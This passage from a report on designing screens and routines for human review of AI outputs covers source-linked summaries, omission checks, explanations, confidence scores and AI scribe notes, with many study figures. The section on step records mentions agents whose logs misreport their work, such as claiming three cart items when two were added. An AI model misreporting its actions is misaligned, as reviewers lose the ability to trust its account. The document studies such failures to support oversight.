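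Working conditions probably account for some of this. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another found the three panels cluttered on a small laptop. Reviewers also need links on the text they are about to accept, but PaperTrail attached the evidence to the chatbot's replies, so participants had to work out for themselves what it meant for the draft.

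The amount of editing is also an imperfect measure of review. Changing "moderate" to "severe" can correct a dangerous error while barely altering the score. A reviewer may also rewrite much of the text without correcting any errors. With 26 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that lower trust by itself leads to better checking.

There is better evidence that doctors like linked summaries than that these summaries affect doctors' accuracy. In the study by Parambath and colleagues, 46 doctors and medical students tried the click-to-inspect interface on two invented patient records. They gave it 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. Several said that finding the exact line with one click saved time and made the summary easier to trust. Participants also liked checking only the statements that seemed important or unexpected, though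 this habit lets plausible errors through. The researchers did not test whether anyone caught an error.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For half of the patients they had only the medical record, and for the others they also had an AI summary with references to the notes. With the summary, they took 9.45 minutes per patient, compared with 10.30 without it, and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet all eight said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven expected to save time.

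The study compared having a summary with having none, so it cannot isolate the effect of the references. When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for about 70% of the questions. The references were at the bottom, and some physicians asked for them to appear when they pointed at a statement, so they would not have to scroll down each time. The request is reasonable, but the study gives no evidence that this change would help them catch more errors.

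### Showing what the output left out

All these links start from a statement in the output, so they cannot lead the reviewer to anything it omits. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". A summary can have an accurate link for every sentence and still leave out the most important diagnosis.

In San Diego doctors' comments on 147 AI summaries, Kahl and colleagues counted 46 reports of missing information and only 5 of invented or wrong information. One summary did not mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the system had processed.

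To find omissions, software has to start from the source, identify what matters and look for it in the output. In the legal prototype by Farzi and colleagues, an AI model lists the facts in a witness's testimony and marks whether each is present, partly present or missing in the summary. The reviewer sees the partly present and missing facts and decides which to add. But the transcripts average about 3,760 lines, and a summary is supposed to leave most of that out, so it is hard to tell serious omissions from sensible ones.

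One solution is to learn from people's past choices. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used records from 5,000 hospital stays with doctor-written summaries to train a model to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would reflect in the summary. When an AI system summarises a new stay, the model selects the 100 sentences it rates most worth including. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each one, and the reviewer sees any that are missing.

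Two doctors examined OmitEHR's top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI summaries. At least one doctor considered 141 of the 250 suggestions (56%) meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28%). When a general-purpose language model identified the important sentences, the figures were 33% and 7%. OmitEHR took less than 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents per summary.

A reviewer would therefore dismiss roughly four to seven of every ten suggestions. That may be acceptable for a short list, but the list may still be incomplete. The study did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the doctors would have had to read the full records. A model trained on past summaries can also learn to repeat their writers' omissions.

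Simply asking an AI model whether anything is missing works poorly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models were worse at noticing content missing from clinical notes than at checking content that was there. Rewording the prompt or taking several votes did not make them reliable. OmitEHR avoids some of this difficulty by asking a hundred narrower questions, each about whether the summary covers a particular sentence.

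Karkehabadi and colleagues instead changed one fact in the source and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the existing summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and change little if it omits it. The method gave a useful signal in 80 pairs of summaries, but the result also depended on how the summary was worded. Reviewers cannot yet rely on it to detect missing facts.

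### A screen for an extracted value

Suppose an AI system fills a spreadsheet with figures from annual reports. One field asks for a company's total revenue in 2025, including businesses it has since sold. The system proposes €412.6 million. The reviewer's screen could look like this:

| Proposed output | Source material |
|---|---|
| Field: total revenue, 2025 | Annual report, page 47: Revenue by segment, in € million |
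| Definition: include businesses sold during the year | Products: 309.4 in 2025; 298.1 in 2024 |
| Value: €412.6 million | Services: 103.2 in 2025; 96.0 in 2024 |
| Accept / Edit / Reject / Pass on | Total: **412.6** in 2025; 394.1 in 2024 |
| | Footnote: excludes businesses sold during the year |
| | Open page 47 / Open the note on businesses sold |

The system copied the number correctly, so a picture of that one cell would seem to confirm it. But the footnote shows that the number does not fit the definition. The reviewer opens the note, finds another €18.9 million from a business the company sold, and corrects the value to €431.5 million.

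For this reason, the excerpt has to include the table's title, units, row and column headings and footnotes. It should be an image of the original page if possible, because software that converts a page to text can scramble the columns. The reviewer then sees what the company published instead of the faulty text that caused the AI's error.

The excerpt stays visible without a click, since a single value leaves plenty of room for it. The CSIRO results support starting with a short excerpt for simple facts, because people worked faster with paragraphs than with the full article, with no measurable loss of accuracy. If the excerpt is not enough, the reviewer can follow the link to page 47.

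### A screen for a summary

A summary needs more of the source and a place for what is missing. Farzi and colleagues put the transcript on the left, the summary in the middle and the results of the automatic checks on the right. They report no test with users, but the arrangement suits the task. Here it is for an imaginary patient whose summary contains two of the errors that doctors reported at San Diego:

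| Patient's notes | Summary | Possibly missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology, 12 March | She has a history of kidney disease. | Assessment for a kidney transplant (kidney clinic, 3 February) |
| Closest passage: "**Severe aortic stenosis** on examination and echo." | **She has moderate aortic stenosis.** | Add / Leave out |
| Previous passage / Next passage / Full note | Her next cardiology visit is in June. | This list may be incomplete |

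The reviewer has selected the second sentence of the summary, and the left column shows the matching passage in the cardiology note. With the two sentences side by side, the reviewer can see that "moderate" should be "severe". If a sentence draws on several notes, the left column should show all the relevant passages. If the software finds none, it should clearly indicate that instead of showing a weak match.

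The reviewer should also be able to read each note in full, and should do so for statements that combine information from several places, because short passages seemed least adequate for those statements in the CSIRO experiment.

The right column lists important content from the notes that the summary leaves out, with the most important item first. Each item opens the original passage, so the reviewer can judge whether it belongs in the summary. The list should be short, because many items will be unnecessary.

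The left column also needs to mark any notes the AI system did not read. At San Diego, the software could handle only a limited amount of text, and doctors' comments mentioned this limit 27 times. One summary covered just two notes. The check for omissions should therefore cover the patient's whole record, including the notes the system did not read.

The PaperTrail study suggests that three columns may be too many for a laptop. On a small screen, the software can keep the list of possible omissions closed while the reviewer checks the summary, and open it before the reviewer accepts the text.

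## What else the reviewer should see, and what to leave out

Source passages can fill most of a laptop screen, and software can also show the reviewer the instructions the AI system received, its reasons, a confidence figure, warning marks, a log of its steps and a list of changes since the last version. All of this takes time to read. Some of it helps reviewers catch errors, but some mainly makes them more willing to accept the output, so they make fewer needless changes and miss more errors.

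### The task and its rules

A reviewer needs to know what the system had to produce. In the annual-report example, the definition of the revenue field showed that a correctly copied number was the wrong one. The reviewer should also see how the system interpreted its instructions, because an output is wrong if it answers a different question, even accurately.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that answers questions about food and disease from a database of scientific findings. Before searching, the tool rewrites each question to fit the database. A question about whether honey helps a cough might become one about which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough. In one session, the tool matched "heart disease" to the narrower "pulmonary heart disease" and found little. The food scientist using it saw the match on the screen, picked the broader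 term and got a fuller answer.

AI systems also fill gaps in their instructions with assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and only two people noticed. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it instead, which only three people noticed. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer.

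A line stating that the agent had assumed non-resident prices and estimated the youth price would have taken seconds to read. Participants in later sessions liked lists of assumptions, although two suspected that a very short list was incomplete.

### The system's reasons

Showing reviewers the reasons for a system's recommendation might help them spot bad recommendations, since those might come with visibly bad reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether to advance any of 48 global health proposals to the next round. They made some decisions without AI help. For the others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject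 the proposal, either alone or with written reasons.

The researchers have since revised their account of the results. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the 2026 version, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, while evaluators without AI help reached the same decision 54% of the time. When people's decisions were judged against a panel of four experts, recommendations alone improved them, but adding reasons removed the improvement.

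The AI's reasons had the most effect when it recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them let fewer weak proposals through, but also rejected substantially more proposals that the experts wanted to advance. The reasons therefore led evaluators to miss more cases where the AI was wrong to recommend rejecting a good proposal.

Earlier versions of the study were more favourable to giving reasons with the AI's recommendation. The first, *The Narrative AI Advantage* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reported that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented this strictness as a sign of rigour. In the 2025 version, both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than working alone, but adding reasons to the recommendation brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version, only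 the recommendation without reasons helped.

The experiment is the same in all three, so the difference presumably comes from how the researchers measured or analysed quality. The 2025 and 2026 versions agree that reasons did not help, but the finding that they did harm is less secure. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) also found that written explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate, and that they made people rely more on AI advice, even when it was wrong. In the CSIRO experiment, too, people with AI explanations missed more errors than people with the source.

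The first version of the MIT Solve study also suggests when reasons might be useful. Evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria if it gave reasons, but reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. When the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if it had given reasons. A reviewer can check a reason such as "the application has no budget" by looking for the budget, but has nothing to check if the reason is "the idea lacks originality".

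### How an average gain can hide weaker checking

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of AI explanations separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They recruited 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student chose one of five treatments in each of 15 exam-style cases. In one case, a 68-year-old man with a previous heart attack and very high levels of fat in his blood needed a drug to lower them.

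For each case, a student first divided 100 percentage points among the five options. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and could revise the figures. Half of the students also saw the AI's medical reasoning. This explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The net effect is:

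0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 percentage points

In 1,000 decisions, explanations would therefore add about 46 correct answers in the cases where the AI was right and remove about 13 in the cases where it was wrong. The 46 come from students who would otherwise have turned down good advice, so they are needless changes avoided. The 13 come from students who would otherwise have found the right treatment despite bad advice. (The fall in the detection rate may differ slightly from 4.9 points, because a student can reject the AI's drug and still choose another wrong one.)

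The average effect is positive largely because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. With these two effects, explanations would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong more than 56% of the time. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy could therefore see an improvement while its reviewers get worse at catching errors.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the students' cases, both kinds end with the wrong drug, so the average is a fair measure. The earlier cost test, however, put a missed error at 200 and a needless change at 20. With those costs, explanations would reduce the cost of needless changes by about 920 per 1,000 outputs but increase the cost of missed errors by about 2,650. Explanations stop being worthwhile once a missed error costs about 3.5 times as much as a needless change.

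Explanations also did the most harm to the students an organisation would most want as reviewers. Among those who knew the subject well and were suitably unsure of their answers, explanations added only 3.6 points when the AI was right and took away 12.4 when it was wrong. The same calculation gives a net loss of about 0.7 points.

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to language models writing equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Students who saw explanations revised their figures as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Their certainty rose by 4.6 percentage points even when the advice was wrong. The participants were students answering exam questions, and practising doctors with a full patient record might find more to object to. A newer model would make fewer errors than GPT-4o, but its explanations for those errors would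 probably be at least as persuasive.

### Confidence figures

Explanations may mislead reviewers more when the AI also shows probabilities. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. The researchers suggest that seeing the probabilities makes students doubt the answer, and the explanation then settles that doubt too easily. Both figures measure the effect of adding an explanation, so they don't show whether a probability on its own helps.

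In the Wikipedia experiment, which had no explanations, a confident prediction made people hurry, while an uncertain one made no measurable difference. A confidence score is therefore more useful for deciding which outputs to send to a reviewer than as something to show the reviewer.

It can also be unclear what a score measures. Lee and colleagues left confidence scores out of VArify because an answer can fail at several points. The tool might match the wrong term, retrieve the wrong findings or draw on a faulty database entry. The available matching score measures only how similar two names are, not whether the answer is true. If an organisation does display a figure, the figure should show how often similar outputs were correct, for example 84 of the last 100 with this score.

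Software could also use the AI's confidence to decide when to show explanations. Khanna and colleagues calculated that showing them only with the AI's most confident advice would achieve 70% of the greatest possible benefit, compared with 52% for showing them every time. They did not test this policy on people. Its weakness is that when the AI is confident but wrong, the reviewer would see a persuasive argument for the error.

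### Marks on suspect passages

Software can also mark the statements that look wrong. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for summaries of many documents. It splits each summary sentence into claims and looks for source sentences with a similar meaning or the same words. A language model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, and the system colours the summary sentence accordingly.

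In one example, a summary sentence stated that Hurricane Harvey strengthened quickly over warm water and reached land as a Category 5 storm. The articles supported the first claim but described a Category 4 storm. The system coloured part of the sentence green and part red, and linked each claim to the relevant article.

Eighteen people used the system on collections of 60 news articles. They did ten tasks with each of three layouts: a plain list of articles, a map that placed them by relevance to the summary, and a map that grouped them by topic. They averaged 6.3 tasks right in 12.3 minutes with the list, and 8.6 right with either map. The relevance map took 8.2 minutes.

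All three layouts had the same coloured marks, so the experiment measured the value of the maps and cannot show whether the marks help. Most of the improvement came in tasks such as identifying the topics in the collection. When participants had to find a contradicted claim, the topic map had a modest advantage over the list, but the overall difference between layouts was not statistically significant. For claims without enough evidence, the choice of layout made no measurable difference.

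VArify highlights the foods, chemicals and diseases named in the answer wherever they occur in the retrieved evidence. One participant saw that the answer mentioned honey but the evidence did not, and concluded that the language model had added it from its own knowledge. A matching term is weaker evidence that the source supports the answer than a missing term is of a lack of support. Another participant checked a database entry stating that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, and found that the source described researchers injecting curcumin into the berries. The study by Lee and colleagues had only six participants and did not measure how many errors they caught.

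A simple calculation shows when marks should help. Suppose software marks a share m of the errors, and the reviewer catches a share a of the marked errors and a share b of the unmarked ones. The detection rate is then:

d = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Suppose a reviewer would catch 60% of errors without marks and catches 90% of marked ones. If the software marks 64% of errors, as the Stanford checker of patient messages did, marking helps as long as the reviewer still catches more than about 7% of the unmarked errors. If it marks only 30%, the reviewer has to catch more than about 47% of the unmarked ones. Software that misses many errors can therefore do harm by drawing attention away from the unmarked text, where the errors may also be subtler. Before adding marks, an organisation should find out how many errors its software misses.

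It is also safer to mark only the doubtful claims, because a green mark discourages the reviewer from checking a claim, and the software will sometimes put one on an error.

### The record of steps

An AI agent may open dozens of web pages before it produces an answer. Many agents provide a trace, a record of their steps that often includes screenshots and a comment on each action. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants found these traces long and repetitive, and they still missed errors. One person ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The agent's account of its work is itself an AI output, so a screenshot or an automatic log of actions is better evidence of what it did.

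The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present the record. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps. A short text described the result and linked to screenshots. A checklist listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people used each format to judge three finished answers, two of which were wrong.

| | Flowchart | Text with links | Checklist |
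|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Each format had its own tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price off a page, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

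For the third study, the researchers built a screen around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant step in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new screen for four and the ordinary trace for four. Accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary trace. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary trace.

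Going by the published averages, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The entire difference in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the old screen (the ordinary trace). The new screen made checking somewhat faster and reduced needless rejections, but it did not measurably help people catch wrong answers. People were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old.

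The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two screens more similar. Even so, it is best to keep the trace in the background and link each requirement to the step where the agent dealt with it.

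### Changes since an earlier version

Some reviewers see the same output more than once, for example after sending a draft back. Several people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to see more clearly how the agent's revised plan differed from the previous one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test a view that shows such changes, so the main argument for it is that it should save time. A reviewer who has already checked a ten-page report can concentrate on the three new sentences.

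The comparison should start from the last version a person checked in full. If the system has revised the text twice since then, comparing only the last two drafts would hide the first set of changes. Ordinary software should make the comparison word for word, since an AI system that describes its own changes may leave some out.

An edit can also make an unchanged sentence wrong. If the system moves an appointment from Monday to Thursday, the instruction to stop eating on Sunday evening is now wrong, but the comparison will show no change there. The reviewer needs the full text beside the list of changes, and should reread anything that depends on a changed name, date or figure.

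### Asking for a judgement first

The order in which reviewers see the answer and the evidence also matters. In an early trial of VArify's basic interface, participants tended to read the answer first and then search the evidence for something that matched it. Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer.

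In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestion. People had to make their own decision before seeing it, wait for it, or ask for it. They relied less on wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

More recent experiments give reason to doubt that making people ask for AI advice protects them much. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were hard, the AI's advice was wrong by design, and participants could always decline to answer. With AI available, almost nobody declined, whether they had to request the advice or it appeared automatically. People with AI were right about a third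 as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones led people to seek and follow the advice less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

Deciding first has limits too. All the medical students recorded their own view before seeing the AI's advice, and explanations still reduced their accuracy when the advice was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have prevented some of the harm. Recording the first judgement also lets the organisation see that the AI caused the mistake if a student switches from the right drug to the wrong one after reading the advice.

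VArify requires less of the user, who first sees a short summary of the evidence and must tick a box to confirm having reviewed it before the answer appears. One of the six food scientists looked through the evidence more closely before ticking the box. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. An AI system also writes the summary, so users could anchor on that instead of the answer. They can also easily get into the habit of ticking the box without reviewing the evidence.

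Making a first judgement takes more effort because the reviewer has to do some of the work independently. Suppose it raises the cost of a review from 2 to 4 and the detection rate from 60% to 70%. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the extra 10 percentage points prevent an average loss of 0.005 × L per output, where L is the cost of a missed error. The extra effort is worthwhile only if L is above 400, so it would be wasteful for most internal notes but sensible for a diagnosis.

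The method suits classifications and recommendations, where the reviewer can record an answer in a few seconds. Asking a doctor to write a full reply before seeing the draft would defeat the purpose of the draft. The doctor could instead note the main advice the reply should give, or the diagnoses a summary must mention, and then compare the draft with that note. This might also help the doctor notice omissions.

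### What to show when

Reviewers also have to want information that appears only on request, or they won't see it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes economist Alex Chan's experiment on loans, in which people welcomed an AI's predictions but, when money was at stake, avoided explanations that might reveal unfairness. Rules on fair treatment should therefore be on the screen from the start.

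The table below gives a starting point based on this evidence. Many of the studies were small or did not use professional reviewers, so an organisation should test its own screen on outputs with known errors.

| Element | When to show it | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Task, rules and assumptions | By default | Include the system's version of the question if it rewrote the original |
| Source passages | By default | Keep the full source one click away |
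| Changes since the last version a person checked in full | By default | Compare the texts with ordinary software and keep the full text visible |
| Marks on doubtful claims | By default in long outputs; after a first reading in short, high-stakes ones | Mark contradicted and unsupported claims and leave the rest plain |
| Record of steps | On request | Link each requirement to the relevant step |
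| Confidence figure | On request, if at all | Give the system's past accuracy at that score |
| Recommended decision or category | After a first judgement if a missed error is costly; otherwise by default | Keep the reviewer's first answer visible |
| The system's reasons | After a first judgement | Link each reason to evidence the reviewer can check |

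## Carrying out the review: accept, edit, reject or pass on

With the evidence on the screen, the reviewer still has to check the output against it. This can work well: *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a reviewer who simply reads a draft from top to bottom tends to correct the sentences that are there, and may not notice that something is absent or that the draft answers the wrong question. Both are easier to notice if the reviewer works in this order:

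1. **Read the task.** Find out what the output is for, who will rely on it and which rules apply. For a reply to a patient, read the patient's message before the draft.
2. **List what the output must contain.** Use the source material, or memory if the reviewer was there. A few words per item are enough.
3. **Look for omissions.** Compare the draft with the list.
4. **Check each consequential claim against the source.** A claim is consequential if someone would act differently if it were wrong. Names, doses, dates, amounts and instructions usually qualify.
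5. **Check the reasoning and scope.** See whether the conclusions follow from the facts, and whether they are broader or more certain than the evidence allows.
6. **Decide, and record why.** Accept, edit, reject or pass on the output. Improve the wording only now, when it is clear which sentences will stay.

For a two-line reply, the list may take a moment's thought. For a hospital summary, it is worth writing down.

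*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a fixed routine. It recommends that hospitals teach clinicians to give priority to medication names and doses, test details, patients' identities and the certainty of diagnoses, rather than only telling them to "review the draft". The case for checking for omissions before these items comes from studies of where drafts go wrong, not from a trial of the order.

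### Why omissions come before polish

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes from recordings of clinic visits. They rated 356 of the drafts for four types of error and scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

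| Type of error | Meaning | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft lacks something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | The AI invented something nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Something from the visit does not belong in the note, or the draft attributes it to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | The content or an omission could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

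Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common error, and the true figure may be higher because the physicians did not systematically check the drafts against the recordings. They made half of their ratings more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a physician who has forgotten a remark will not notice that it is missing.

Other evaluations have found an even larger gap between omissions and hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites work by Grolleau and colleagues in which 25 of 100 AI summaries had omissions and 2 had hallucinations.

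Hallucinations were more dangerous than omissions when they did occur. At Davis, physicians rated 22% of hallucinations 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions, so a reviewer still has to check individual claims. The check for omissions comes first because they are easier to overlook. An invented dose stays on the page until the reviewer reaches it, but reading a fluent draft can change the reviewer's idea of what the note should cover. A missing fact can also overturn the conclusion, which wastes any time already spent polishing it.

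Much of the work of review is adding things. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewing 248 notes added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Some of the additions were probably things nobody had said aloud, such as what the doctor saw during an examination. The AI had no way to include these, so the reviewer has to add them.

Reviewers can use past omissions to decide what to put on the list. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that the scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms patients had reported. Normal findings are easy to forget because they don't seem to call for any action. But if a note doesn't record that the patient denied chest pain, the next doctor can't tell whether anyone asked.

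### One clinic note, step by step

Imagine a woman with type 2 diabetes who sees her doctor about an ankle she hurt in a fall two weeks ago. During the examination she mentions that she has been losing weight and feels tired. Her husband, who has come with her, remarks that he takes medication for anxiety. The doctor thinks the ankle is probably sprained, recommends rest and a support bandage, and wants an X-ray if it is no better in a week. The doctor also halves her dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, because it upsets her stomach. She is to return in a month and have a blood test one week before that. The AI scribe drafts this note:

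> Left ankle pain for two weeks after a fall. Type 2 diabetes. Takes medication for anxiety. Ankle mildly swollen. Assessment: ankle sprain, no fracture. Plan: start aspirin for ankle pain. Continue metformin at current dose. Have blood drawn in one week. Return in one month.

The note has to tell the next clinician what happened and what the patient should do now. Before opening the draft, the doctor lists what the note should cover: the ankle and the plan for it, the weight loss and tiredness, the change in metformin and the reason for it, the blood test, and the next appointment.

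Comparing the list with the draft shows that the weight loss, tiredness and possible X-ray are missing. The doctor then checks each medication, instruction and date, and finally the diagnosis. Most errors in the table below closely follow examples from Davis, and the last column gives the severity physicians there assigned to those examples.

| In the draft | At the visit | Problem | Severity at Davis |
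|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about weight loss or tiredness | The patient mentioned both | Omission | 4 |
| Takes medication for anxiety | Her husband takes it | Accidental inclusion | 2 |
| Start aspirin | Rest and a support bandage | Hallucination | 4 |
| Continue metformin at current dose | Halve the dose | Wrong instruction | 5 |
| Blood test in one week | One week before the next appointment | Wrong date | 2 |
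| No fracture | Probably a sprain; X-ray if no better in a week | Too much certainty, and an omission | No similar example |

The metformin instruction is the most dangerous error in the note, but it is also one of the most natural-sounding sentences, so a doctor who checked only what looked odd would probably accept it. Checking the reasoning gives another clue, because the draft includes an order for a blood test but omits the symptoms that explain it.

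The history in the draft needs only two changes, so the doctor edits it. Three of the four instructions in the plan are wrong, so it is safer to delete the plan and write a new one from the list. The doctor records the reason in one line: "Plan rewritten: invented aspirin, wrong metformin dose, wrong test date. Weight loss and tiredness added." The doctor then reads the whole note once more to make sure the new plan does not contradict the history.

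A colleague who had not been at the visit and had no recording could not do this. The draft is coherent, and neither the husband's medication nor the metformin instruction would look wrong. The colleague should pass the note on to the doctor who saw the patient.

### What clinicians change, and why

Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes mostly concern clinical facts. Guo and colleagues compared AI drafts with the final text of 200 notes by 73 clinicians in the UC Irvine hospital system in California. Of the 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved procedures, tests or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 11.6% involved terminology and 7.2% tone or certainty. Some passages fell into more than one category. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. Others made a conclusion more cautious, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to".

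The researchers did not check whether the draft or the edited version was correct, so these figures are not error rates. Clinicians also edit drafts for reasons other than accuracy. In another study by the same group, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 UC Irvine clinicians described why they edited. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a note that gave a patient her spouse's history of a transplant. But 25 mentioned the detail their specialty requires, 25 mentioned billing or legal needs, and 26 wanted notes that were more professional or quicker to read. A neurosurgeon, for example, had to make sure the note recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers ask for this before they approve an operation.

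An edit is therefore weak evidence that the AI made a mistake. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays to bring them up to a common standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text by other physicians. At Davis, the ear, nose and throat specialists reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their 21 notes with data on edits, compared with 9.0% for all the notes with such data.

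An unedited note also doesn't prove that the review was careless. According to figures from the Davis scribe's vendor, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI wrote them. But physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so a physician who checked every word could have left far more than 14.9% of notes unchanged. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, about 42% of notes had no recorded edits, and the share was almost the same in the first two months of use as afterwards. This gives no sign that users became less careful, but it cannot show how carefully they read at the start.

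If the 143 unedited notes at Davis contained serious errors at the same rate as the rated drafts, about eight notes with a serious error would have gone into patients' records. The number should be lower if the physicians read all the notes carefully. Someone would have to compare the unedited notes with the visits to find out, so the share of edited notes is a poor measure of review on its own.

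### A test with an invented procedure

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested what doctors do with a known hallucination. Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five doctors deleted these entries, and the least experienced left them in.

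The result is encouraging, but one error and six readers are too few to establish a detection rate. The conditions also favoured the doctors, because they had already written their own note on each case, which is a thorough way to list what the output must contain. A doctor who sees the draft first has no such note to compare it with.

The drafts also contained six omissions. Of the 36 notes the six doctors had written by hand for those cases, 21 lacked the item missing from the draft. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant, but it is also possible that doctors and the AI tend to overlook the same things. If so, a list made from the patient's record would catch omissions that a list made from memory would miss.

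Editing a draft took a median of 32.0 seconds, compared with 69.5 seconds for a handwritten note, although familiarity with the cases may account for some of the difference. Three senior doctors then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

| | Written by hand | AI draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
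| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The edited drafts were better than the handwritten notes on all three measures, but slightly less complete and correct than the drafts the doctors had started from. Some doctors may have cut useful details for brevity. The evidence for this is weak, because the raters saw each AI draft six times and may have recognised it. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the edited drafts were still more concise, but the other differences were no longer significant. Even so, a reviewer who shortens a draft should check the result against the list again.

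### Editing or starting again

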